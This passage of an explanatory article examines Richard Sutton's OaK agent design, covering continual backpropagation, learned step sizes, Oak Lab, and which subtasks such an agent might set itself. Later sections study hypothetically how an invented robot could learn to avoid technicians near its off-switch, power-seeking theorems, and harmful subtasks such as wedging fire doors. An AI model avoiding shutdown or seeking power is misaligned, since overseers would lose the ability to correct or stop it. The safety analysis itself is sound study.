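Their remedy is to keep replacing the units that the network uses least. Continual backpropagation does the following on every update:

1. It changes the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It adds one to the age of each hidden unit and updates the unit's utility, a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer.
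3. It finds the units old enough for replacement. Younger units are exempt.
4. If a replacement is due, it takes the eligible unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

The formula for the utility is

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 makes a contribution of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on that update.

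A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it can't disturb the network's predictions. It also has no utility, so without the age limit the algorithm would soon replace it again. Replacement is slow: in one experiment the rate was one in 100,000 per update, or about one new unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation did better than every other method and showed no sign of losing plasticity. In a second image test, the network started with five classes and received five more at a time until it had 100. A conventional network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, while continual backpropagation removed the deficit. The simulated ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps with continual backpropagation added to PPO.

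Part of the benefit may come from keeping weights small. L2 regularisation, an older method that pulls every weight towards zero, also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks. In the ant experiments, Dohare and colleagues combined it with continual backpropagation because the results otherwise depended too heavily on the exact settings. L2 regularisation alone made the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour.

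These experiments didn't test forgetting. The ImageNet network never had to return to an earlier pair of classes, and in the second image test the network kept training on the old classes as new ones were added. On ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues also reset the network's final layer at the start of each task, which effectively signaled that the task had changed. An OaK agent would get no such signal, though Dohare and colleagues gave none in their other experiments.

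### A step size for every weight

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and that the cure begins with giving every weight its own step size. Most of these would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that needed to change. For a prediction y made from weighted features, Sutton and colleagues write the update in the Alberta Plan as

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

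where y* is the correct answer, xᵢ is the feature after rescaling, and αᵢ is the step size for that one weight. With a million weights, nobody could choose the step sizes by hand.

IDBD, short for Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, learns them from experience. Sutton published it in 1992. For each weight, it stores two extra numbers: βᵢ, the logarithm of the step size, and hᵢ, a fading memory of recent changes to the weight. After an error δ = y* − y, it makes four updates in order:

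1. βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ
2. αᵢ ← exp(βᵢ)
3. wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ
4. hᵢ ← hᵢ × max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢδxᵢ

Here θ is a small constant that sets how quickly the step sizes change. The first line compares the weight's current correction with its recent ones. If they point the same way, the weight has been moving too slowly, so its step size grows. If they point in opposite directions, the weight has probably overshot or followed noise, so its step size shrinks.

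Suppose the robot predicts how many cups it will find in the living room, and one of its features equals 1 when guests have visited. The step size and θ are both 0.1, and h starts at zero. After the first visit, the prediction is one cup too low, so the weight rises by 0.1 and h becomes 0.1. If the next prediction is 0.8 cups too low, β rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 and the step size grows to about 0.1008. If the prediction is 0.8 too high instead, the step size falls to about 0.0992. These small changes compound, so a feature such as "the radio is on", whose errors go up and down at random, would end up with a step size close to zero.

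This is the "online cross-validation" in the OaK abstract. The agent uses each new example to test whether its previous updates helped, so it doesn't need separate test data.

*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) compared IDBD with ordinary gradient descent on a stream of examples with 20 inputs. Only five inputs affected the answer, and every 20 steps one of those five reversed its effect. Over 200,000 steps, the average squared error was 3.63 for gradient descent with a single step size and 1.49 for IDBD, largely because IDBD learned not to adjust the weights of the 15 irrelevant inputs. Earlier researchers had used this problem to show why step sizes should adapt, so it suits IDBD well.

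Ramesh and colleagues also introduced FADE, which learns how quickly each weight should decay towards zero. The step size controls how fast a weight takes in new information, and the decay rate controls how long it retains old information. Weights for irrelevant inputs came to decay by about 90% per step, and those for relevant inputs by about 2%. Using FADE and IDBD together reduced the error to 1.25.

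Both methods assume that the prediction is a weighted sum of features. In a deep network this holds only for the final layer, so Ramesh and colleagues applied FADE only there. They tested it on images of handwritten characters in 47 classes, and shuffled the class labels every 2,500 images. FADE averaged 81% accuracy over 5 million images, compared with 61% for the previous best method on this problem. But a fixed decay rate on the final layer reached 80% when they tuned it carefully. Learning the rate helped mainly by letting the method work even from a poor starting value.

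Quick forgetting helps in the character test because the old labels are useless after each shuffle. Another test required some retention, because a network had to learn 20 outputs, six of which stayed the same while the rest kept changing. FADE reduced the error on all 20. However, the network was trained on every output at every step. The robot would need to retain its party skills through a month without using them, which these experiments did not test.

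Learning from one example at a time also causes a more basic problem, which is that a single update can be far too large. Suppose the robot's value estimate adds up the weights of its active features, each equal to 1, and its step size is 0.1. With three active features, an update moves the estimate by 0.3 of the error. With 30 active features, it moves the estimate by three times the error and badly overshoots. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result they want and work back to the step size. For a value estimate V, they use

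α = η / ‖∇V‖²

where η is the fraction of the error to remove, and the denominator measures how sensitive the estimate is to its weights. In the example the denominator is simply the number of active features. With η at 0.3, the step size is 0.1 for three active features and 0.01 for 30, and either way the estimate moves by 0.3 of the error. They use a similar rule to limit how much one update can change the policy.

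Sutton is one of the paper's five authors. The method meets the Alberta Plan's requirement that an agent learn from each event as it occurs. In tests that included continuous control and choosing among discrete actions, it often did as well as methods that store experience and replay it many times. This is important progress on stable learning, but controlling the size of each update doesn't by itself determine which memories to protect.

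### Where do new features come from?

Continual backpropagation is also a simple example of how an agent could discover features. It generates a candidate feature at random, improves it by gradient descent, and keeps it if it proves useful. Dohare and colleagues trace this idea of generating and testing features to Selfridge's Pandemonium of 1959. Sutton argues for it in the Sequoia Capital interview on the grounds that gradient descent moves only in directions already known to help, which is slow and doesn't let the network keep growing more complex. A conventional network starts with random variety and uses it up.

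Testing random candidates takes too long when there are many possible combinations. Suppose the robot has 1,000 features, makes ten updates a second, and tries one new pair of features every 200 updates, or every 20 seconds. Trying all 499,500 pairs once would take about 116 days, and trying every combination of three would take about 105 years. A larger network could test more candidates at once, and gradient descent can improve a candidate that starts out only roughly right, but the robot would still need a way to guess which combinations are promising.

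In 2022, Sutton and colleagues left open how to construct features that become useful quickly, how experience with earlier tasks could guide the construction, and how to do this without making the agent perform worse in the meantime. They also wanted features to include traces of older signals, since the robot has to remember the cup it passed on the landing. This adds more candidate features, because a signal's value now, a second ago or two minutes ago could matter.

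Testing is also difficult because the utility score in continual backpropagation mostly reflects recent updates. If a unit responds only during parties, its utility falls by 1% on every update between them. At ten updates a second, less than 0.3% of it remains after a minute. If the robot used an age limit of 1,000 updates, the best setting in the 100-class image test, a new unit would be safe from removal for 100 seconds, which is too short if the next party is three weeks away. Averaging utility over a longer period would protect such units, but it would also keep useless ones for longer.

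The score also measures how strongly a unit affects the next layer, and a strong effect can be harmful. Learned step sizes might help to rank features, but the agent would have to consider the weights too. IDBD gives irrelevant features small step sizes, and a feature whose weight has settled at the right value should also have a small one. A small step size suggests settled knowledge if the weight is large, and a feature the agent can discard if the weight is near zero. Neither number measures whether a feature leads to an option that improves planning, which OaK's ranking also has to take into account.

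### Which parts have run together?

Wayfarer comes closest of the recent agents to running the first half of the cycle. Lintunen and Machado gave it separate networks for its features, its options and choosing among those options, and trained all three while the agent played. The options take the agent to new places, and what it sees there improves the features, which then change the options.

Some of the resulting skills worked in places the agent had never visited. After 0.4% of its training, the agent had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, but it already had one option that went right and down ladders and another that went left and used ropes. Both worked in later rooms without further learning and avoided the deadly skulls. In Pitfall!, one option jumped over holes and climbed back up whenever it fell in, but the agent never scored above zero in that game. Its median score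 over all ten games was 0.69, on a scale where random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1.

Wayfarer lacks option models and planning. It also learns a fixed number of features, stores its experience for replay, and ends each option at random, with the same probability on every step. Lintunen and Machado also list preserving plasticity among the things still to add.

| Work | Tested on | Learns a step size for each weight | Replaces weak features | Learns options | Plans with options |
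|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 STOMP experiments | Two gridworlds | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dohare and colleagues | Images, simulated ant | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ramesh and colleagues, IDBD with FADE | Streams of numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sharifnassab and colleagues | Prediction and control tasks | No, calculates the size of each update | No | No | No |
| Lintunen and Machado | Ten Atari games | No | No | Yes | No |

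Joining these parts would create new problems, and one has already appeared in Wayfarer. Its options depend on features that keep changing, so an option that used to earn reward may later do something else. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained the network that chooses among options on the single actions the agent takes while following one. The ordinary policy can then keep the useful behaviour even if the option changes. An OaK agent couldn't rely on this alone, because its planner needs the option to stay stable long enough for the agent to learn a model of it.

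Replacing features would also disturb the models. If the robot's model of an option predicts 1,000 features from 1,000 features, each new feature requires 1,000 new weights just to predict its value when the option stops. With ten options, that makes 10,000 new weights, and at the replacement rate in the earlier example, the robot would need another 10,000 every 20 seconds. It would probably have to replace the features in its models much less often than the other units in its network.

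Most of this work used simulations, which can pause while the agent computes. *Physical Atari* (2026) presents a platform for real-time reinforcement learning on robots. Running such an agent there would be a harder test of whether the agent can learn and plan fast enough.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The company eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans as it acts, using 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data,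 which should reduce the computation they need.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that the 20-watt goal is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. At ten steps a second, 20 watts provides two joules per step, or two trillionths of a joule for each parameter. Learned step sizes make the target even harder to meet, because IDBD stores two extra numbers for every weight.

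Sutton expects hardware to improve a hundredfold, so a 2,000-watt version today would put the goal within reach. He and Javed gave a timeframe of five to ten years. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, as Sutton assumed, it would improve about 100-fold in ten years but only about tenfold in five. Javed thinks better algorithms could already do it on less than 2,000 watts, though they haven't demonstrated this.

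Oak Lab's first research post is about learned step sizes. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, ordinary gradient descent attributes each error to all of a network's parameters, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. Sutton and Javed extended IDBD to neural networks in a method called NetworkIDBD, which credits only signals that help with prediction. In their tests, it found the real pattern when noise overwhelmed gradient descent. The method addresses the problem that Ramesh and colleagues avoided by adapting only the final layer. This work belongs to the early steps of the Alberta Plan, well before options and planning.

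Sutton hopes to combine learned step sizes with the generation and testing of features "in the next couple years". Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks this will deter large laboratories with products to protect. Oak Lab plans to stay small at first. Sutton told the MIT audience that he could imagine the core of the finished design taking up about five pages of code, The Tech reported.

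Agents built on language models are far more capable in late 2026 than anything built from OaK's parts. Businesses already use them to write software, while Wayfarer is still below the human reference score on most of its Atari games. But a language model with frozen weights can adapt to a user only through its context. Javed acknowledged an exception in Cursor, a coding-tools company that has updated the weights of some of its models with data from many users. He wants a model that one person can teach without competing with 100,000 others. The Next Web notes that the leading models train in data centres that draw megawatts, and a single megawatt is 50,000 times Oak Lab's 20-watt target. The comparison is too favourable to Oak Lab, because many users share the result of one training run and the 20-watt agent doesn't exist. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough,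 but his impression, not based on measurement, is that skilled use of language makes up only 20 to 25% of intelligence. Javed believes developers could use Oak Lab's kind of learning algorithm in a new language model if they trained it that way from the start.

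## What subtasks would such an agent set itself?

Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete OaK agent, so any answer is an inference from the design. Sutton and his colleagues have described the agent's choice of subtasks in three ways, which don't always lead to the same subtasks.

### Variation, rank and play

The 2022 paper by Sutton and colleagues recommends a subtask only for a feature whose weight is sometimes high and sometimes low. In the Alberta Plan, the agent chooses features for subtasks by rank, and continually re-ranks them by how useful they are in learning and planning.

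In his talks, Sutton explains the idea through play. His June 2025 lecture in Singapore included a video of a baby exploring its toys, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Uzwyshyn's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes two examples he added at NeurIPS, a young orangutan on a low vine and an orca balancing a barrel on its back. Sutton told his MIT audience that such play isn't random and that all types of animals do it, The Tech reported. He compared it with people deciding to learn soccer, cycling or a foreign language. In OaK's terms, play is how an animal makes subtasks and practises solving them. For example, the sound of a toy is a feature, and getting the toy to make that sound again is a subtask. The orca's feature is having the barrel on its back.

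Variation and rank should lead to similar choices in the long run. A feature with a large, steady weight might rank high at first because it helps predict reward, but if the resulting option never improves a plan, curation should eventually remove the subtask.

Play is harder to explain this way. A rattle brings the baby no food, so if food were the only reward, the rattle's sound would have a weight of zero and would fail the 2022 test. The sound could still rank high if the ranking gave credit for predicting signals other than reward, since knowing how the rattle works helps the baby predict what it will hear. The plan allows for this, because its agents learn many such predictions, but Sutton hasn't said how much credit the ranking should give them.

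Sutton also hasn't given a formula for which problems are worth playing with. Bagaria and colleagues choose subgoals using novelty spikes, which is one way to make the idea exact. An agent that followed these spikes would stop playing with the rattle once the sound became familiar, whereas under the 2022 test a subtask remains worthwhile as long as the feature's weight keeps changing.

The ranking isn't specified either, since the Alberta Plan leaves open how to score a feature. The 2022 paper suggests that the success of planning should influence which features become subtasks, but this would require search control methods that nobody had invented. Some descriptions, including the MIT CSAIL lecture abstract, leave out selection, as if every new feature became a subtask. An agent with thousands of features couldn't handle that many subtasks, so it would need some kind of ranking.

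### An invented delivery robot

Consider a robot that delivers parcels in a ten-storey office building. The robot and all its numbers are invented. It earns a reward of +1 for each parcel it delivers, and it has enough computing power for two subtasks. Five of its features, each equal to 1 or 0, are

- the store-room door is open
- the battery is full
- a lift is waiting for the robot
- a tenant on the ninth floor has given it permission to enter
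- the robot is still switched on.

The table shows how much each of the first four adds to the robot's estimate of future reward during one week. On Wednesday there is a large order for the ninth floor, and the parcels are in the store room. On Thursday every parcel is for the ground floor.

| Feature | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
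| Door open | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Battery full | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Lift access | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Permission | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

If the robot ranks features by their average weight, its two subtasks are for lift access and the battery. If it ranks them by how much their weights vary, the subtasks are for lift access and permission, and the battery drops from second place to last.

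**Door open.** This feature's weight varies, so it would get a subtask if the robot had room for a third or fourth. Under the option, the robot would go to the store room and open the door, making any worthwhile deliveries on the way. A robot that chose subtasks by novelty would practise with the door in its first few days and then move on.

A **full battery** helps by about the same amount every day. The stopping bonus would never exceed 0.2, so an option for charging would differ little from what the robot already does for its main task. The robot doesn't need a subtask to seek a full battery, because its value function already assigns value to one. The case for a subtask would be stronger if the weight changed more, for example if the number of parcels doubled every December.

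**Lift access** comes first by either measure. Under this option, the robot would go to the nearest lift, call it and wait. The stopping bonus is largest on Thursday, when the lift is no use for the day's work, so the subtask differs most from the main task that day. The robot could use Thursday to practise for Friday.

**Permission.** The weight is zero on most days and high on Wednesday, so permission is a good candidate under the 2022 test but a poor one by average weight. Following this option, the robot would find somebody on the ninth floor, ask, and wait for an answer. What the robot learns depends on how it detects permission. If the feature becomes 1 when anybody taps "yes" on its screen, the robot will learn to ask whoever taps soonest, whether or not that person has the authority to let it in.

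These results also depend on which other features the robot has. If it built the combined feature "a lift is waiting and there is a parcel for upstairs", that feature could have a weight of about 0.9 all week, while the weight for lift access alone settled near zero. Neither weight would then vary enough for a subtask. So a weight varies partly because the robot's description of its world is incomplete, and with better features the 2022 test could produce fewer subtasks. In a small, unchanging world the robot could eventually run out of subtasks. Sutton expects this never to happen in the real world, because an agent's approximations there will always be severe, as he told Sequoia Capital.

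### Would it try to stay switched on?

The fifth feature equals 1 on every step the robot experiences, which makes it useless for learning. In step 1 of the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues rescale each feature to

(x − μ) / σ

where μ is the feature's recent average and σ its standard deviation. For a feature that is always 1, both the top and the bottom of this fraction are zero. A practical program would set the result to zero, and a constant that the learner adds to every estimate would take over the feature's contribution. "Still switched on" would then have no influence on any prediction, so it would rank last. It would never be novel either.

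Without the rescaling, its weight might rise in busy months and fall in quiet ones, and it would technically pass the 2022 test. But the option would have almost nothing to do, because the robot could collect the bonus by stopping anywhere except in the shutdown state, where the 2022 paper sets every feature and the stopping value to zero.

Warning signs of a shutdown are different, because they come and go while the robot is running. Suppose "a technician is nearby" equals 1 just before somebody switches the robot off for the night. The robot's state was worth 8, and it received no reward on its last step. What it learns depends on how its builders record the gap:

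- If the shutdown counts as the end of an episode, nothing of value follows, and the error is 0 + 0 − 8 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on the technician falls by 0.8.
- If the robot's next step is the following morning, in a state also worth 8, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 8 = −0.08. The weight falls by only 0.008.

In the first case, the robot would learn that having technicians nearby predicts less reward. A subtask always aims to make a feature high, so the robot would also need the opposite feature, "nobody is near the switch". It could set itself a subtask for that feature while the feature's weight was still changing, and the resulting option would be to go somewhere without technicians. In the second case, the robot would have little reason to avoid being switched off for a night. The Alberta Plan favours problems that continue without resets, which is closer to the second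 case, unless the builders count the hours the robot is off as steps without reward.

The robot could not learn from a permanent shutdown after it happened, so it would have to generalise from temporary shutdowns or predict the loss with its model. It could also avoid shutdown without a subtask, just as it charges its battery without one, if its value function came to assign a low value to shutdown.

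### Would broadly useful features rank high?

Charge, access and permission help with many different deliveries. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced agents with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. If he was right, an agent that ranks features by usefulness might put resources, access and continued operation near the top.

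Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a state's power by averaging, over many possible reward functions, the best value an agent could obtain from that state. They leave out the reward for the state itself and rescale for the discount rate.

Suppose every place in the building gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot can stay in any place it can reach. If it can reach only one place, it averages 1/2 per step. If it can reach two, it can choose the better of two random draws, which averages 2/3. With n places the average is n/(n + 1), or 0.9 for nine. A lift gives the robot more power because it adds places to choose from.

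The theorem is about which choices are best for most reward functions. Any reward function can be rearranged by swapping rewards between states. If one choice leads to a set of long-run outcomes that includes a copy of everything the other choice offers, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one.

Suppose the robot can end up switched off, parked on the ground floor or parked on the ninth floor. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Being switched off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because it is a single state with no way out, while a running agent usually has many other places to end up.

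An OaK agent would meet few of the theorem's conditions.

| Condition | Would an OaK agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in | No. The Alberta Plan doesn't expect observations to give complete information |
| The world's rules stay the same | No. The plan is designed for worlds that change |
| The agent behaves optimally | No. It relies on approximations |
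| One set of outcomes contains a copy of the other | It depends on the world. Irregular chance events can break the match |
| The agent maximises average reward (for the shutdown result) | Yes, in the plan's later steps |
| Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | No. Designers choose the reward with a purpose |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed one of the limits in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showing that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. It only has to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its inputs, such as the rewards, can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If each setting that favours the smaller set has n distinct rearrangements that favour the larger set, then at least n times as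 many settings favour the larger set.

Whether changing an agent's rewards changes where it goes depends on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge with rewards for the items the player is carrying at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning agent, never leaves the first room, so changing the items' values can't send it to another one. An agent that can explore three more rooms may stay in the first room for the key if the key is worth more than a sword. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Wayfarer, the Atari agent built by Lintunen and Machado, gets beyond the first room, so DQN's failure no longer shows how far agents can get in this game.

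We can infer that a successful version of OaK would probably be retargetable, because OaK is meant to work with any reward in any world. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable, but they don't see how to apply their theorem to a partly observed world with infinitely many states, which is the kind of world OaK is designed for.

Another gap is that neither theorem is about subtasks. The theorems compare many reward functions, while an OaK agent ranks features for just one. The delivery robot's situation is partly comparable, because each day's list of parcels makes different places valuable, much as a new reward function would. A feature's average weight over many days therefore resembles the average that Turner and colleagues use to define power, so a robot that ranked features by average weight should favour lifts and batteries.

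By the 2022 test, however, the more constant a feature's value, the less reason the agent has to build a subtask around it. Lift access does well by both standards because it is useful on most days but not all. Broadly useful features should therefore often rank high, but only those whose usefulness varies should keep their subtasks.

Experiments support a harmless version of this inference. Turner and colleagues point out that the bottlenecks found by Menache and colleagues in 2002 are useful for many goals, and agents have long learned options for reaching bottlenecks such as doorways. But those methods were designed to find bottlenecks, so they don't show that an agent ranking its own features would choose resources or continued operation.

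### Why most subtasks might be small

Even if the most useful features are general, most of the robot's subtasks could still be local. The ten-storey building might have 200 doors but only a few lifts, and the robot has one battery. With room for two subtasks, the robot could use both for broadly useful features. With room for 200, it would have to use most of them for particular doors, desks and corridors.

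Small subtasks can also help with planning. An option for opening one door is useful even if it offers the best total only in the corridor outside that door. Sutton's examples of play, with a piece of string, a toy or a barrel, are on the same scale.

Keeping options open can be harmless too. Turner and colleagues' results suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possible futures. They also constructed a world in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Their result about average reward predicts where an agent will tend to end up, but not every step it will take.

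The skills agents have discovered for themselves so far are mostly local, like Wayfarer's options for ladders, ropes and holes. Reward affects those options only indirectly, by influencing which ones the agent chooses and therefore what experience it learns from. Lintunen and Machado cite work by Tse and colleagues that builds reward into the features, which leads to options that take reward into account.

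Some of Wayfarer's options also avoided deadly skulls, although nobody gave the agent a subtask of staying alive. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burda and colleagues for a similar point about curiosity. In Atari games, avoiding death helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to see something new, since dying usually sends the player back to familiar screens. An agent that chose its subtasks purely through play could therefore learn to keep itself running as part of many small skills.

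## Does anything in the design limit those subtasks?

Several parts of the OaK design limit how much reward an agent may give up for a subtask, how long the subtask lasts and how many subtasks the agent can keep. Only the reward separates harmful subtasks from harmless ones, and only for harms that somebody has attached a penalty to.

### Reward along the way

Sutton and colleagues write that reward-respecting subtasks "strongly constrain the space of options". They meant the constraint to help in finding options useful for planning, but it is also the design's main protection against bad options. The household robot loses 5 points when it breaks something, so it has a strong reason to learn to reach the kitchen without breaking anything.

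Nothing else in the house carries a penalty, so an option that wakes the baby, scratches the floor or shuts the cat in a cupboard earns the robot the same reward as one that doesn't.

Some harms happen after the option has stopped. Suppose the robot leaves a glass on the edge of a table, and ten seconds later somebody knocks it off. The option's own sum has already ended, but the stopping value includes the estimated value of the final state, so the loss still counts if the robot has learned a negative weight for "glass at the edge". It would probably learn that weight only after losing several glasses this way.

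### The bonus weight

The bonus weight sets how much reward the agent will give up for a feature. Suppose the kitchen door has become stiff, and pulling it hard may knock a glass off the shelf beside it. The robot has no cup, so leaving the door shut is worth 0. If the chance of a breakage is p, and we ignore discounting, opening the door is worth

- for the subtask, with a bonus weight of 0.7: 0.7 − 5p
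- for the main task on a quiet day, with a weight of 0.2: 0.2 − 5p

Under the main task, the robot should open the door only if the risk of breaking a glass is below 4%, but under the subtask it should do so at any risk up to 14%. With a bonus weight of 100, it would open the door even if a glass was certain to break, much as the option with that weight went straight through the penalty field in the two-room grid.

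The 2022 definition limits the bonus weight to one of the feature's largest past weights, so an agent can't value a feature above its highest past estimate. But if "past" means the agent's whole life, the largest weight can never fall, and one bad overestimate will inflate the bonus permanently.

The rule can also preserve an outdated value. Suppose an open patio door had a weight of 0.7 last summer, when the family left cups outside. This year there is a toddler, an open patio door often leads to breakages, and the weight has fallen to −3. The stopping value uses 0.7 and leaves out the current weight, which is the only number that reflects the breakages, so the robot keeps learning to open the door. The same mechanism lets it practise for the next party on a quiet day.

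The 2022 experiments, with their hand-set bonus weights, don't show how well the rule works when an agent applies it to its own estimates.

### Time, computing power and curation

Discounting limits how long a subtask can usefully last. At a discount rate of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a bonus loses half its value in about seven seconds, and the bonus for a five-minute errand shrinks to almost nothing. Designers who want the robot to learn errands will therefore choose a rate closer to 1. At 0.9999, the bonus takes about eleven and a half minutes to lose half its value. Under average reward there is no discounting, so this limit doesn't apply. Even with discounting, a planner can string short options together to complete a longer task.

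A time limit also does little to prevent harm, since the robot can knock over a vase in a second. Discounting can even make things worse, because it shrinks later penalties along with later bonuses. If the robot leaves the freezer open and a 5-point penalty follows 1,000 steps later, the penalty counts for only 0.0002 points at a discount rate of 0.99. The stopping rule has the same weakness. It ends an option when continuing is no longer worthwhile, and the agent judges that by reward and bonus.

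Finite computing power limits how many subtasks an agent can have and how complex their features can be. Sutton and colleagues point out that computer power is "never infinite" however fast it grows. A robot that can hold ten subtasks has fewer chances to go wrong than one that can hold a thousand, but a single harmful subtask could still cause trouble. This limit will also rise as computing power grows, because the Alberta Plan favours methods that make use of extra computation. With a hundred times the memory, an agent could hold linear models of a hundred times as many options, or of the same number of options over ten times as many features.

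Curation removes useless subtasks, but it can keep harmful ones that are useful to the agent. Suppose the delivery robot learns to wedge a fire door open with a trolley, which saves 20 seconds on every trip, and its reward doesn't include fire safety. The planner chooses this option several times a day, so the option, its model and its subtask all build up excellent records. Curation would delete an equally dangerous option that saved no time, but the agent may construct the same feature again later.

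### Posing a subtask without pursuing it

A less obvious limit comes from off-policy learning, which lets an agent pose a subtask without pursuing it. An agent poses a subtask when it fixes the cumulant and stopping value and starts learning a solution, and pursues it only when it chooses actions in order to solve it. In the Alberta Plan's base agent, one primary policy, trained to maximise reward, chooses every action. The agent can learn about its other subtasks while following that policy, much as the agent in the 2022 gridworlds learned while wandering randomly. A robot could in principle have a complete option for opening the patio door without ever opening it.

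Planning can lead the agent to pursue a subtask it has set itself. Sutton and colleagues tested their plans by letting the agent choose again at every step. Whenever the planner rated a longer option highest, the agent took its next action from that option's policy.

The planner does apply a stricter standard than the subtask, because its totals leave out the stopping bonus. Suppose the stiff kitchen door carries a 10% risk of breaking a glass:

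| | Value of the open door | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subtask | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The planner on a quiet day | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The planner after a party | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The robot learns the option but doesn't use it on quiet days. It may use it after a party, when an open door is worth the risk. It would never choose the patio-door option while that door had a weight of −3. This is a safeguard, so a list of an agent's subtasks could look more alarming than its behavior.

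However, the safeguard depends on the same reward, so it wouldn't stop the robot from wedging the fire door. It also depends on the option's model, which may be inaccurate if the robot has never followed the option from start to finish. If the robot commits to an option until it ends, the bonus influences every action until then.

Play is harder to reconcile with this separation. Random wandering was enough to learn from in a grid of 72 cells, but a robot at a closed door, choosing among four actions at random, would have about one chance in 17 million of producing a particular sequence of twelve. To learn a skill like that, the robot has to attempt it deliberately, as Sutton's baby tries to make the toy sound instead of waiting for it to happen by accident. People set themselves problems "and then we worked on achieving them", Sutton said at MIT, according to The Tech. If play is as central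 to intelligence as he believes, an OaK agent will have to pursue many subtasks before planning for the main task would favour them. The household robot might then practise on the stiff door on a quiet day, at a risk the main task would not justify.

Designers could separate the options an agent executes from those it only models. A lecturer at McGill University (2022) suggested in course slides that the options an agent executes could, and perhaps should, be separate from the option models it uses to work out which behaviour led to reward. The lecturer added that options for exploring have to take the agent consistently away from where it is. An OaK agent built this way could practise a small set of options that people had checked, and model the rest without executing them. Its models would be unreliable wherever the approved options never took it. The designers would also have to stop the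 planner from acting on unapproved options, so the agent would lose some of the benefit of having learned them.

### Why not forbid some subtasks?

The owners of the office building might want to prohibit the delivery robot from ever blocking a fire exit, entering an office without permission or disabling its own off-switch. Such prohibitions conflict with OaK's aim of domain generality.

The robot starts without any idea of a fire exit. It may eventually construct a feature whose value is high near fire exits, or several features that overlap with the idea, or none. To enforce the rule, somebody would have to find the right features and keep finding them as curation replaced old ones. The designers could avoid this by installing a fixed detector trained on pictures of fire exits, but then they would be supplying knowledge about buildings. The Tech quotes Sutton as saying that "in no way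 are all possible sub-problems built in". A list of forbidden sub-problems would likewise cover only the dangers the designers had thought of.

Domain generality doesn't entirely rule out a list of prohibitions. In the same lecture, Sutton predicted that future textbooks would agree that designers should build in "some good domain knowledge" as well as letting agents grow their own. A few prohibitions would make OaK less general but wouldn't stop it from working.

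### No finished agent to inspect

People could also examine the agent's subtasks before putting it to work. OaK would make this easier in one respect than it is with most neural networks, because the agent has an explicit set of subtasks, each with a feature, a model of where the option leads and a record of its usefulness. An inspector who found an option that reliably ended with the fire door open could remove that option.

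But the findings would soon be out of date. The algorithms that construct subtasks run on every time step, or 864,000 times a day for the household robot. If it replaced one of its ten subtasks each week, all ten could be new after ten weeks. A check on one robot also wouldn't cover the others. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he expects many minds with a single design, and Javed added that they would learn different things because they had different experiences.

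Inspection would still be necessary even if such a mind maintained the coherence Sutton wants, because its knowledge of how to wedge a fire door could be perfectly coherent and accurate.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, after an attacker has modified it, will ever violate a set of safety conditions. The question becomes tractable over a fixed, finite period. The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to an OaK agent, which isn't arbitrary because its designers know its learning rules. The finite-period result suggests a practical policy of checking whether the agent will stay safe for a limited period, then checking again.

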